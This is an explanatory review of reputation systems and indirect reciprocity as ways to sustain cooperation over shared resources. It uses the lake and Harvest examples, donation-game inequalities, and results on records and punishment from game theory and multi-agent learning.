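# Reputation systems for sustaining cooperation among self-interested agents

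## Shared resources, self-interested agents and reputation

A reputation system records how agents have behaved, evaluates that behavior and shows the evaluation to others who may deal with them later. Buyers and sellers on online marketplaces do this with ratings, and people did it with references and gossip long before the internet. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to get some payoff, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Biologists, economists and computer scientists all study reputation, largely because a group can ruin something its members share even though every member would rather keep it.

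### The tragedy of the commons

Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they take as much as they like, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses these rules in a simulation where language models play the fishers.

If each fisher takes 10 tons, 50 remain and double back to 100, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Now let one fisher take 20 tons while the other four keep to 10. Forty tons remain and grow to 80. To bring the lake back to 100 the group has to leave 50 tons in the water the next month, which gives them 30 tons to share, or 6 each. Over the two months the greedy fisher has landed 26 tons instead of 20. The others have 16 each instead of 20, and the group as a whole is 10 tons poorer.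 (If nobody rebuilt the stock, everyone would be stuck at 8 tons a month, and the greedy fisher's extra 10 tons would be gone after five months. Greed pays best when somebody else helps to pay for the repair.)

Restraint is no better for a fisher when the others are greedy. If four fishers take 20 tons each, only 20 remain. A fifth who takes all 20 ends the fishery. If the fifth takes only 10, the stock grows back to 20, which the five boats then split at 4 tons each. The fifth fisher ends up with 14 tons, 6 fewer than by taking everything, and the fishery lasts only one more month. If all five reason this way, each catches 20 tons once, whereas a year of restraint would have brought each of them 120.

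*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made this pattern famous with the example of a pasture open to all, on which each herdsman keeps as many cattle as possible. Hardin's entry for Econlib, an economics website, traces the argument to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who asked in 1832 why the cattle on common land were so "puny and stunted". Lloyd answered that a herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing.

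Economists call a fishery or pasture of this kind a common-pool resource because many people can use it, it is hard to fence off, and each user's take leaves less for the rest. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, list groundwater, irrigation systems and access to geosynchronous orbit as further examples. They also distinguish the stock of a renewable resource (the fish in the lake) from its flow (the new fish each month). The flow that users live off depends on the stock, so taking too much today leaves less for everyone later.

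The lake is also a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (here, over-harvesting), yet all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate by holding back. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal conditions, following earlier work. Each agent must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and better than when it cooperates alone among defectors. Defecting must also bring an agent more than cooperating does, either when few others cooperate (the "fear" condition) or when most others do ("greed"). The lake meets both the fear and greed conditions. Greed motivated the fisher who gained 6 tons at the expense of four restrained neighbors, and fear motivated the one who would have lost 6 tons by sparing the last fish.

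Ruin is not inevitable, since Elinor Ostrom's field studies document many communities that have managed shared resources for a long time. But the theory does imply that self-interested users need something beyond the resource itself to restrain their use.

### The donation game

Much of the theory of reputation uses a smaller model, the donation game, in which a player can give another player a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to themselves. If the player declines, neither player's payoff changes. When two players each decide whether to help the other, the first player's payoffs are as follows.

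| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| First player defects | *b* | 0 |

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, mutual help gives each player 2 and mutual refusal gives each 0. If only one player helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 3. Each player avoids the cost by refusing to help, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual help to mutual refusal. Game theorists call any game with this ordering of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

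In a large population, the same two players may never meet again, so a donor cannot count on the recipient to return the favor. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) explain in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* that the donor may still have a reason to help, because the donor's action affects its reputation, which affects how others treat it later. In this form of cooperation, called indirect reciprocity, third parties help an agent because of how it treated others.

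The donation game is useful because it is so simple, but it doesn't include a shared resource. Refusing to donate hurts one known person once, whereas over-harvesting hurts everyone a little until the stock recovers. A result about donations therefore offers some evidence about fisheries and pastures, but researchers still have to test it in a setting where the stock can run out.

### Learning agents and the Harvest environment

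Harvest is the standard computer simulation of such a setting. Its agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. After each action, a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, its reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state of the world. The agent learns from experience by adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time.

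Later rewards normally count for less than immediate ones. The agents in Perolat and colleagues' study discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per time step, so a reward 100 steps away was worth about 37 percent of the same reward now. The agents were also self-interested, meaning that each maximized only its own reward from the environment.

Perolat and colleagues called their version the Commons Game, and later researchers mostly call it Harvest or Commons Harvest. Agents move around a two-dimensional grid and pick apples by stepping on them. Each apple pays a reward of 1. A picked apple can grow back in the same place, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

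| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

A well-stocked patch thus replaces its apples about ten times as fast as a nearly bare one, and a patch that agents have stripped stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the game resets. An agent working alone has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of an episode. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) point out in *Melting Pot 2.0* that an agent does have a reason when others are around, because another agent may take that apple first. This is an example of the fear condition discussed earlier.

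*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) shows how much agents can lose by not cooperating, even in a test with only two of them. Each agent earned about 0.3 per step when both sometimes waited for apples to regrow and neither attacked the other, but about 0.06 when both attacked and stripped the trees.

Each agent can attack others with a time-out beam, which removes the target from play for a fixed number of steps (25 in the 2017 version). A hit doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the target can't pick apples while it is out, and the attacker loses the time it spent chasing and aiming.

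Versions of Harvest differ. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, for example, the highest regrowth rate is 0.025 per step, a quarter of the 2017 figure. Apple counts are therefore much more useful for comparing results within a study than across studies.

### Measuring how a group does

In a single-agent problem, researchers can simply track the agent's reward. That is not enough here, since one agent can do well while the group falls apart. Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures, which later studies of Harvest have largely kept:

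- Total reward (also "efficiency" or "utility") adds up the apples that all agents collect. Some studies report it per agent or per step.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, steady picking from start to finish gives about 500. Steady picking that exhausts the trees halfway through gives about 250.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality. The formula is E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), where N is the number of agents and Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i. If ten agents collect the same amount, equality is 1. If one of the ten collects everything, it is 0.1.
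- Peacefulness is the average number of agents in play, meaning not in time-out, at each step. A group of ten that always has two members knocked out scores 8.

These measures can move in opposite directions, and in the original experiment they did.

### The 2017 baseline

Perolat and colleagues gave each agent its own small neural network and let them all learn at once. The agents could not communicate and had no record of past conduct. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases.

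For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents explored. They began by moving at random and picking apples they came across, and the trees stayed full. The beam brought them no benefit, so they soon stopped using it. Total reward in this phase was close to its peak.

Then the agents became good at picking apples, and the group's results got worse. Each agent harvested as fast as it could, so the trees had no time to recover, and in a typical episode from this period the last apple was gone after about 500 steps. At the low point, the agents were collecting less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

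Yields recovered from about episode 1,500 because of how the agents used the beam. They learned that knocking out a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began doing it when apples were plentiful too. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the trees survived. Total reward and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, while peacefulness steadily fell. When the researchers disabled the beam in a separate run, the agents often stripped the map of apples before the episode ended.

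The agents solved the resource problem to some extent by reducing the number of agents that shared the resource, not by learning to hold back for the sake of the group. In a further experiment, only one of twelve agents had a working beam. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. On maps where walls made a territory easy to defend, rewards became more unequal.

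The fighting was also a social dilemma. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter how many others used it, which pushed everyone toward using it. But the group would have earned the most in total if seven agents had not used it.

These networks were very small by today's standards, but more capable agents have also exhausted the orchard. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues put eight current language models into a variant of Harvest, in teams of five copies of the same model. Every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, made the orchard last much longer than the rest by waiting for regrowth, but it stopped waiting when it shared an orchard with four other models. It wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others." The test was harder than the 2017 game in one respect, because the agents had to work out hidden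 rules about which apples were worth the most and regrew fastest. But the note shows that the agent understood the dilemma and over-harvested because it expected the others to.

### What a reputation system would add

The 2017 agents could not keep a record of each other's conduct, and even much larger networks would not have helped. Each agent saw itself as blue and its opponents as red, so it could see that one of them was stripping a patch but could not recognize that opponent later and treat it differently.

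A reputation system can discourage over-harvesting in four steps: observe, judge, share and respond. First, someone has to see the act and connect it to a particular agent. In Harvest, an agent sees only part of the map, so if no other agent sees a patch being stripped, nobody's reputation changes. An assessment rule then turns the observed action into a good or bad reputation. A rule that marked agents down for picking any apple would give careful and reckless harvesters the same bad reputation, so agents would have no incentive to take care. The judgment next has to reach the agents who will meet the over-harvester in future, because in a large group one witness's bad opinion has little effect. Finally, those agents have to treat agents with bad reputations differently, for instance by withholding help from them or aiming the beam only at them, because otherwise over-harvesting has no more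 consequences than it did before.

A failure at any step breaks the incentive. If each of the four steps works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a bad act leads to worse treatment only about 41 percent of the time.

Agents that learn from reward face a further difficulty. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, describe how an agent in a donation game bears the cost of an action at once but receives the benefit only later, after a third party has judged the action and future partners have changed their behavior in response. An agent can therefore be subject to a working reputation system and still fail to learn that its own conduct causes others to treat it better or worse.

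A designer can avoid much of this by rewarding agents directly for a good reputation. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) adds each agent's reputation score to the reward it gets from apples. This intrinsic reward, which comes from the designer rather than the environment, makes a good score worth having even if no other agent ever acts on it. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, working at the AI Safety Camp, a research program, considered changing the rewards but decided against it. They thought it unrealistic for real shared resources, whose users already have their own objectives. They proposed instead to give the agents a transparent record of each other's conduct and leave every reward function unchanged. The central question is whether information alone can get self-interested agents to spare the resource without fighting over it.

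## How a public record can make cooperation pay

A record of past conduct gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate if other agents act on the record and the agent will meet them soon enough. In the donation game from the previous section, a single inequality shows how strong that reason is.

### The cost now and the benefit next round

Consider one agent in a large population that plays the donation game repeatedly. In each round, agents are paired at random, and both partners decide simultaneously whether to give up *c* so that the other gains *b*. Each agent has a public record, which is good if the agent helped in its latest round and bad if it refused, an assessment rule called image scoring. All the other agents are discriminators, which help partners with good records and refuse those with bad ones. A discriminator sees its partner's record with probability *q* and otherwise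 treats the partner as good.

One selfish agent with a good record now has to decide whether to help its current partner:

1. Refusing saves *c* straight away. It doesn't change what the agent receives in this round, because the partner is responding to the record from the round before.
2. Refusing also gives the agent a bad record. Its next partner will see that record with probability *q* and withhold the benefit, so the agent expects to lose *qb*.
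3. The loss comes one round later, so the agent multiplies it by its discount factor γ, which makes it worth γ*qb* now.
4. Nothing else changes, since the agent's next action will replace this one on its record.

Helping therefore pays when γ*qb* > *c*.

With a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent breaks even when partners see the record about 22 percent of the time. If they see it half the time (*q* = 0.5), the agent saves 1 by refusing but loses 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25, so it should help. If they see it only a fifth of the time (*q* = 0.2), the loss falls to 0.9, so the agent should refuse.

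A longer memory would not sustain cooperation in the low-visibility case, even if one refusal gave an agent a bad record forever. An agent that always refused would save 1 in every round and lose an average of 1 (a fifth of the benefit of 5) in every round after the first. After discounting, its savings would total 10 and its losses 9. To change the agent's choice, a designer would have to make records easier to see or put more at stake in each meeting.

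Delay also weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose an agent has the Harvest agents' discount factor of 0.99 per step and must wait 100 steps for its next partner. Giving up 1 now to protect a later benefit of 5 would be worthwhile only if others saw its record at least about 55 percent of the time.

### From natural selection to learning agents

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published a model of image scoring in which indirect reciprocity can support cooperation only if the probability of knowing someone's reputation exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio, or *q* > *c*/*b*. This is the inequality above without discounting (γ = 1). In their evolutionary model, strategies that earn more become more common through reproduction or imitation. An agent that learns from its own rewards adapts differently, so the condition does not automatically apply to it.

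Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, proved a version for reinforcement learners. Their agents use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They proved that a set of policies is stable, meaning that learning returns to it after a small disturbance, if every action it prescribes is strictly the best reply to what the other agents do. Checking whether discriminators are stable therefore only requires comparing two long-run rewards. When everyone is in good standing, helping a good partner is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ), and refusing once before going back to helping is worth (*b* − γ*c*)/(1 − γ) − γ*qb*. With the numbers above and *q* = 0.5, these come to 40 and 38.75. The first minus the second is always γ*qb* − *c*, so discriminators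 are stable exactly when γ*qb* > *c*.

Geng and colleagues proved this only for agents that must refuse partners with bad records and can learn only how to treat partners with good ones.

The result would fail without the restriction. Under image scoring, refusing a bad partner damages an agent's record just as much as refusing a good one. If protecting the record is worth *c*, it is worth *c* whoever the partner is, so a selfish agent would help everybody. But if all agents did that, a bad record would have no consequences and the reason to help would disappear. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) points out that an agent in such a system will help some partners and not others only if it is indifferent between helping and refusing.

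The problem disappears when assessment rules consider the partner's reputation as well as the action, so that refusing a bad partner need not hurt a good agent's record. Geng and colleagues also examined eight rules of this kind. They did not have to fix any action in advance, and found that cooperation is stable when γ > *c*/*b*, provided that agents can almost always see each other's records. They derived the same threshold for two agents who meet in every round and stop cooperating for good after a single defection, as long as the agents rarely act at random. A fully visible record can therefore give strangers as strong an incentive to cooperate as a lasting relationship would.

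### Why universal defection remains an equilibrium

All of this assumes that other agents respond to records. If they refuse to help anyone, regardless of record, a good record earns an agent nothing. Helping then only lowers its payoff by 1, no matter how patient it is or how visible its record is, so it does best by refusing too. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior.

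If defection is strictly the best action in a single round, then defecting in every round regardless of the records remains an equilibrium, even when the records are better. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) proved this for a very broad class of record systems in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*.

What the record does change is the reward for cooperating when others do. The table shows an agent's total discounted payoff in the example with *q* = 0.5, depending on what it does and what everyone else does. (In the right-hand column, the discriminating agent loses a little because it helps the partners whose bad records it can't see.)

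| | All others discriminate | All others always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent discriminates | 40 | −5 |
| Agent always defects | 27.5 | 0 |

Here the best choice depends on what the others do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma defecting would be better in both columns. The game therefore resembles a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each should hunt the stag only if the other will. Anastassacos, García and colleagues describe the effect of reputation this way in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and note that defection remains an equilibrium even under an assessment rule that supports cooperation well.

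When records are hard to see, the game is no longer a stag hunt. With *q* = 0.2, an agent that always defects among discriminators collects 41 in total, while one that cooperates collects 40, so defecting is again better in both columns.

Real groups will often fall between the two columns, with some agents acting on records and others ignoring them. If a share *x* of the population acts on records, an agent with a bad record loses only γ*qbx*. In the example with *q* = 0.5, helping is worthwhile only if more than about 44 percent of the others act on records, or about 22 percent if records are fully visible. Below the threshold, each agent has good reason to ignore its own reputation.

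A reputation system therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Cooperation is hardest to establish at the start, when no agent has yet seen another treat good and bad records differently. This is a serious problem for agents that learn by trial and error. Those that Anastassacos and colleagues trained with standard Q-learning mostly ended up defecting.

### Cooperation among strangers without records

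The donation game with discriminators is one example. Economists have asked more generally what outcomes patient, self-interested strangers can sustain when they can use any strategy. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys the results, many of which are folk theorems. A folk theorem shows that players who care enough about the future can sustain a wide range of outcomes in equilibrium, including full cooperation.

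Cooperation does not strictly require a public record. In 1992 Michihiro Kandori studied a population of fixed size whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. They don't know who their partners are, and they see only what happens in their own matches. Under a contagion strategy, each player cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone from then on. A single defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until the whole population is defecting. A player who is patient enough will not start this process, because it will eventually hurt that player too.

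Larger groups require more patient players. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so defection takes about ten rounds to spread through a thousand people and about twenty to spread through a million. The patience required is surprisingly modest, but for any given level of patience, the punishment comes too late to deter defection once the population is large enough.

The bigger weakness is that Kandori assumes there is no noise, so players never make mistakes and always see correctly what their partners did. With the basic contagion strategy, a single mistake would end cooperation everywhere. Glenn Ellison fixed this in 1994 by letting the population restart cooperation from time to time, for example on a public random signal. The revised strategy survives occasional errors in a group of a given size, but not if the group grows while each member's error rate stays the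 same.

Persistent defectors do more damage than occasional mistakes. Wolitzky describes a result, proved with Takuo Sugaya, in which each player has a small independent chance of being someone who always defects. In a large enough anonymous population, players then earn little more on average in any equilibrium than they would if everyone defected, however patient they are. A normal player who secretly copies the habitual defectors adds only one to their number, and the other players cannot punish this because they cannot distinguish it from ordinary variation.

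Recognizing one's partners doesn't solve this problem either, unless each pair of players meets often. In a big group, a player learns about only one partner per round, so finding out about everyone would take a very long time. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that, under mild conditions, cooperation becomes possible again if partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they play.

In the same 1992 paper, Kandori proved a second theorem that is closer to a reputation system. If every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and a fixed rule updates it after each match, the community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) notes that small communities can cooperate with no information about other people's histories, but very large ones need at least some.

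### What a record has to contain

In 2010, Satoru Takahashi constructed equilibria in which players cooperate fully in the prisoner's dilemma while seeing only what their current partner has done in the past, not what that partner's earlier partners did. The model assumes that each player sees the partner's complete record without errors. It also assumes an infinite population whose members all start playing at the same time, live forever and discount later payoffs.

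Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) tested how far that conclusion holds in a more realistic model, where players enter and leave the population and the record system sometimes makes errors. Their positive results apply when lives are long and errors are rare, which is the most favorable case for cooperation. They also required equilibria to be strict, meaning that every player strictly prefers the prescribed action. An indifferent player has no incentive to punish anyone, so an equilibrium that relies on indifference can easily break down.

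How a public record sustains cooperation depends on what it contains. Some systems, such as image scoring, record only a player's own actions. Clark and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma with two numbers, on a scale where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. The temptation *g* is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the loss *l* is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. When the record shows only a player's own actions, players will treat good and bad partners differently only if the damage a defection does to their record is worth more than *g*, so that nobody cheats a cooperator, but less than *l*, so that they are still willing to defect against a defector.

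In the donation game this is impossible, because helping costs the same whatever the partner does. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, both *g* and *l* equal 0.25. Players help everyone if the damage that defecting does to their record is worth more than 0.25, and help no one if it is worth less. Either way, a player's record doesn't affect how others treat it, so the player might as well defect. Clark and colleagues proved that universal defection is the only strict equilibrium whenever *g* is at least as large as *l*. This doesn't contradict the result for reinforcement learners, because Geng and colleagues fixed in advance how their agents treated bad partners.

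The prospects are better when *l* exceeds *g*, as in games where cooperating alone is especially costly. The 2019 paper gives the example of animals that mob a predator, which is much more dangerous for one than for many. In such games, own-action records can support almost complete cooperation if *g* is below 1 or if *l* is greater than *g* + *g*². Otherwise universal defection is again the only strict equilibrium. (This part of the theory also assumes that two partners never settle for an outcome when they could both do better by coordinating on another one that neither would want to abandon.)

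The strategies behind these results can be elaborate, but Clark and colleagues had earlier analyzed a simple one. The system counts a player's recorded defections, and the player stays in good standing until the count reaches a limit. Two players cooperate if both are in good standing and defect otherwise. The limit has to be high enough that honest players don't lose their good standing over a few recording errors, but not so high that newcomers can defect freely for years. This strategy works when *g* is less than *l*/(1 + *l*), and as lives become long and errors rare, the share of cooperators can reach at most *l*/(1 + *l*). With a temptation of 0.5 and a loss of 2.5, that is about 71 percent.

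The analysis also extends to groups that contribute to a public good, which is closer to the problem of a shared resource. If contributing is sufficiently more attractive when others contribute, players can sustain cooperation by contributing only when everyone in their current group has a good record. If contributing is less attractive when others contribute, the only strict equilibrium has no contributions. Whether a simple record of past conduct can protect a fishery may therefore depend on whether a fisher loses more or less by holding back when others overfish.

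A slightly richer record avoids this dependence. If the system records what both players did in a match, it can count defecting against a cooperator as an offense without penalizing two players who defect against each other. In the equilibrium that Clark and colleagues constructed, players in good standing cooperate with one another and defect against those in bad standing. An offender returns to good standing after a set number of rounds of mutual defection. The punishment has to last long enough to deter cheating, but if it lasts too long, recording errors will leave too many players in bad standing. When players live long and errors are rare, this supports nearly full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game, without requiring players to know their partners' entire social history.

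These theorems assume that players cannot tamper with the record, and the conclusions can change if they can. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, players can erase parts of their own records. Players with intermediate lifespans can then sustain some cooperation when *g* is larger than *l*, but none when *l* is larger than *g*. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern for tamper-proof records of a player's own actions.

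Own-action records can also work in any prisoner's dilemma if players are given an alternative to defecting. Clark and colleagues added an option to walk away, which leaves both players with less than they would get from mutual cooperation. The system can then mark players down for defecting but not for leaving, so everyone can walk away from known defectors without harming their own records. Players have no reason to leave a cooperative partner, because doing so makes them worse off.

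## What others can do to someone who over-harvests

In the donation game, a discriminator punishes a bad partner by not helping. This hurts only that partner, and the discriminator keeps what it would have given up to help. Users of a common-pool resource can't punish an over-harvester this way, because the over-harvester takes from the resource rather than from them.

In the lake example, the stock recovers only to 80 tons after one fisher takes 20. If the other four cut their catch to 5 tons each, 40 tons remain and double back to 80, so the greedy fisher can go on taking 20 tons every month while they catch less. If the others retaliate by trying to take 20 tons each, the five boats empty the lake and everyone loses. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes the same problem in group projects, where members who withdraw to stop free riders from exploiting them also lose the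 benefits of cooperating.

A bad record therefore has to cost the over-harvester something through a separate channel. There are four main possibilities:

| Response | Who bears the cost | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary exclusion | The excluded agent loses its harvest, and the agent that excludes it loses time | Everyone still harvesting |
| Refusal of help in other dealings | The offender loses the help | The refuser saves the cost of helping |
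| Choice of partners | The rejected agent loses the joint work, and the others have to check records | Agents with good records |
| A smaller allocation | The offender gets less, and somebody has to run the system | Users who receive the withheld share |

### Temporary exclusion

In Harvest, agents can exclude one another with the time-out beam. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to take an extra apple that it ought to leave for regrowth. The figures here are illustrative. The apple is worth 1, a time-out lasts 25 steps, the agent normally earns 0.1 apples a step, and its discount factor is 0.99. A time-out that starts immediately costs the agent

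0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99²⁴) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁵) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.2 apples.

Restraint therefore pays only if taking the apple would raise the chance of a time-out by about 45 percentage points (1 divided by 2.2). The increase is what matters, not the overall risk. If others hit the agent 60 percent of the time when it holds back and 70 percent of the time when it doesn't, it should take the apple. (The calculation ignores any apples the agent would later pick itself thanks to the regrowth, which would lower the threshold somewhat.)

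Delay makes deterrence harder. If the time-out comes 50 steps later, the agent loses only about 1.3 apples in present terms, and the chance of a time-out has to rise by about 74 percentage points to deter over-harvesting. After a delay of about 80 steps, even a certain time-out doesn't deter it. A certain time-out also fails if the agent earns less than about 0.045 apples a step, because it has little to lose. Exclusion is therefore a weak deterrent in an orchard that is already nearly bare, where restraint matters most. Doubling the time-out to 50 steps would reduce the required increase to about 25 points, but it would also keep wrongly accused agents out for twice as long.

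### Refusing help, choosing partners and cutting shares

People who share a resource often depend on each other in other ways. In *The survival of the conformist*, Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin (2011) modeled a community with an agreed limit on harvesting. Users who respect the limit refuse to help those who exceed it, for instance by not lending them machinery or transport to take their crops to market. Nobody can observe the stock directly, but users can infer how much their neighbors take by comparing yields.

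The penalty in this model grows with the number of users who comply, since a violator then has fewer people to turn to. But compliance also leaves more of the resource, which benefits violators most because they harvest the most. Users gradually imitate whoever is doing better, so the community can end up with full compliance, full violation or a stable mixture, depending on the balance between these two effects.

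Choosing partners works if the choosers control something that the over-harvester wants to join. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated groups whose members could see each other's reputations. Cooperation lasted when every existing member had to approve a new candidate, but not when anyone could join and individuals could only decide whether to take part. A boat crew can use such an approval rule, but it has less effect on an open lake, where a fisher rejected by every crew can still fish alone.

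An allocator can act on the resource itself. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated a network in which each agent can contribute to several local pools. The pools grow, and an allocator divides the proceeds among nearby agents. When the shares were equal, cooperation fell to almost zero because agents that contributed nothing received as much as the rest.

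Shares in proportion to contributions kept cooperation at about 50 percent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. One problem was that an agent needed a minimum stock to contribute at all. An agent that fell below the minimum could not contribute, so it received nothing under this rule and had no way to recover. An allocator trained by reinforcement learning raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3. Its policy protected agents with few connections from this trap, rewarded contributions by those with a moderate number, and redistributed resources away from the best-connected. These shares depended on what agents were contributing at the time, so the simulation is only indirect evidence about penalties for past over-use. (Raphael Koster and colleagues have tested a learned allocator on people.)

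An allocator needs control over the resource. An irrigation authority may have that control, but the agents in Harvest do not, so they must rely on each other to respond to over-harvesting.

### Who pays to punish?

Suppose one of ten agents in Harvest spends five steps chasing an over-harvester and hitting it with the beam. If each agent collects 0.1 apples a step, the punisher gives up 0.5 apples. The target misses 25 steps and leaves 2.5 apples for the other nine agents, or about 0.28 each if they share them equally. The punisher therefore loses about 0.2 apples overall, while the other eight agents each gain 0.28 without helping. If the target behaves better afterwards, everyone shares that benefit.

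Punishment raises the second-order free-rider problem. As Henrich and Boyd explain, punishers provide a public good, which others can exploit by cooperating in the main activity but leaving punishment to others. These second-order free riders do better than the punishers.

Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, describe how cooperation breaks down when some cooperators leave the punishing to others. When everyone cooperates, there is nobody to punish, so punishers do as well as other cooperators. But whenever a few defectors appear, punishers use up resources punishing them and fall slightly behind the cooperators who don't. Punishers become rarer each time, until too few are left to deter defectors, who then take over.

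Sasaki and Uchida's solution is to exclude free riders from sharing the proceeds. Suppose four members of a group of five each contribute 1 to a pot that then triples to 12. If all five share it, each receives 2.4. If one contributor excludes the free rider, the four contributors receive 3 each. The excluder gains 0.6, so excluding is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If exclusion is certain to work and its cost is low enough, excluders can even spread through a population of defectors, because a lone excluder keeps the whole return on its contribution.

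The model assumes that detecting free riders takes little or no effort. If monitoring lowers excluders' payoffs, cooperators who never exclude anyone do better than excluders, and full cooperation is no longer stable. This is a serious limitation for reputation systems, since observing others and judging their conduct take time and effort.

An institution could also pay the punishers. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), simulated agents on a grid could cooperate, defect, or cooperate while also punishing or rewarding others. Paying the punishers led to more cooperation than paying the rewarders. Also paying ordinary cooperators reduced cooperation, because some of the money then went to agents that did nothing to enforce cooperation.

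### Linking the commons to mutual aid

*Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models a group whose members punish by refusing help, which avoids the cost of punishing. Each member first decides whether to contribute to a collective project at a net personal cost *C*. Restraint on a commons is one such contribution. The members then play a mutual-aid game. In each period, one randomly chosen member needs help, and every other member can give that person a benefit *b* at a cost *c*. After each period, the game continues with probability *w*.

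The model compares three strategies. Defectors neither contribute nor help. Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone. Shunners contribute but help only members in good standing. A member who fails to contribute is in bad standing for life. One who contributes but later fails to help someone in good standing can regain good standing by helping in a future period. Members who intend to help fail by accident with probability *e*.

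In a group of *n* members, Shunners can resist a few Defectors when

((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)) × (*b* − *c*) × (1 − *we*) > *C*.

The left side is roughly what a member gains from mutual aid over a lifetime. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, groups have 100 members, help adds 2 to the recipient's payoff and takes 1 from the helper's, accidents happen 5 percent of the time, and mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average. The left side is about 17.9. Contributing lowers a member's payoff by 5, so a Defector avoids that loss but gives up much more in mutual aid. With the other numbers unchanged, mutual aid would have to last at least about six periods on average to support contributions.

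The same model explains why Shunners don't lose out to Cooperators. When a member accidentally fails to help and falls into bad standing, a Cooperator still gives up *c* to help that member. A Shunner refuses, keeps *c* and stays in good standing. Accidents therefore favor those who punish by withholding help, whereas they put punishers at a disadvantage when punishment is costly. The group loses *b* − *c* whenever somebody withholds help. An experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues had already linked a collective project to mutual aid among real people.

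Fowler (2005), *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that the model leaves out people who contribute to the project and then accept help without giving any. Cooperation breaks down when such people enter a simplified version of the model. Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply. The objection seems weaker against the original rules, under which anyone who refuses to help a member in good standing loses their own good standing, and Shunners stop helping them.

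Other limitations are harder to avoid. Panchanathan and Boyd assume that every member knows everyone's history, and they do not analyze what happens when members disagree about who did what. Universal defection is also stable. The condition above does not include the benefit of the collective project, so the same mechanism can enforce a norm that harms the group, provided that members lose less by complying than by being denied mutual aid.

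The link is also hard to introduce. In a village where people already help one another but do not care who overfishes, the first Shunners refuse to help neighbors who overfish. The other villagers don't consider overfishing an offense, so they see the Shunners refusing to help people in good standing, and they stop helping the Shunners. The longer mutual aid lasts, the more the Shunners lose. A small group of Shunners therefore cannot take over, even if they interact with each other somewhat more often than they would by chance.

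### Punishment that pays whoever the target is

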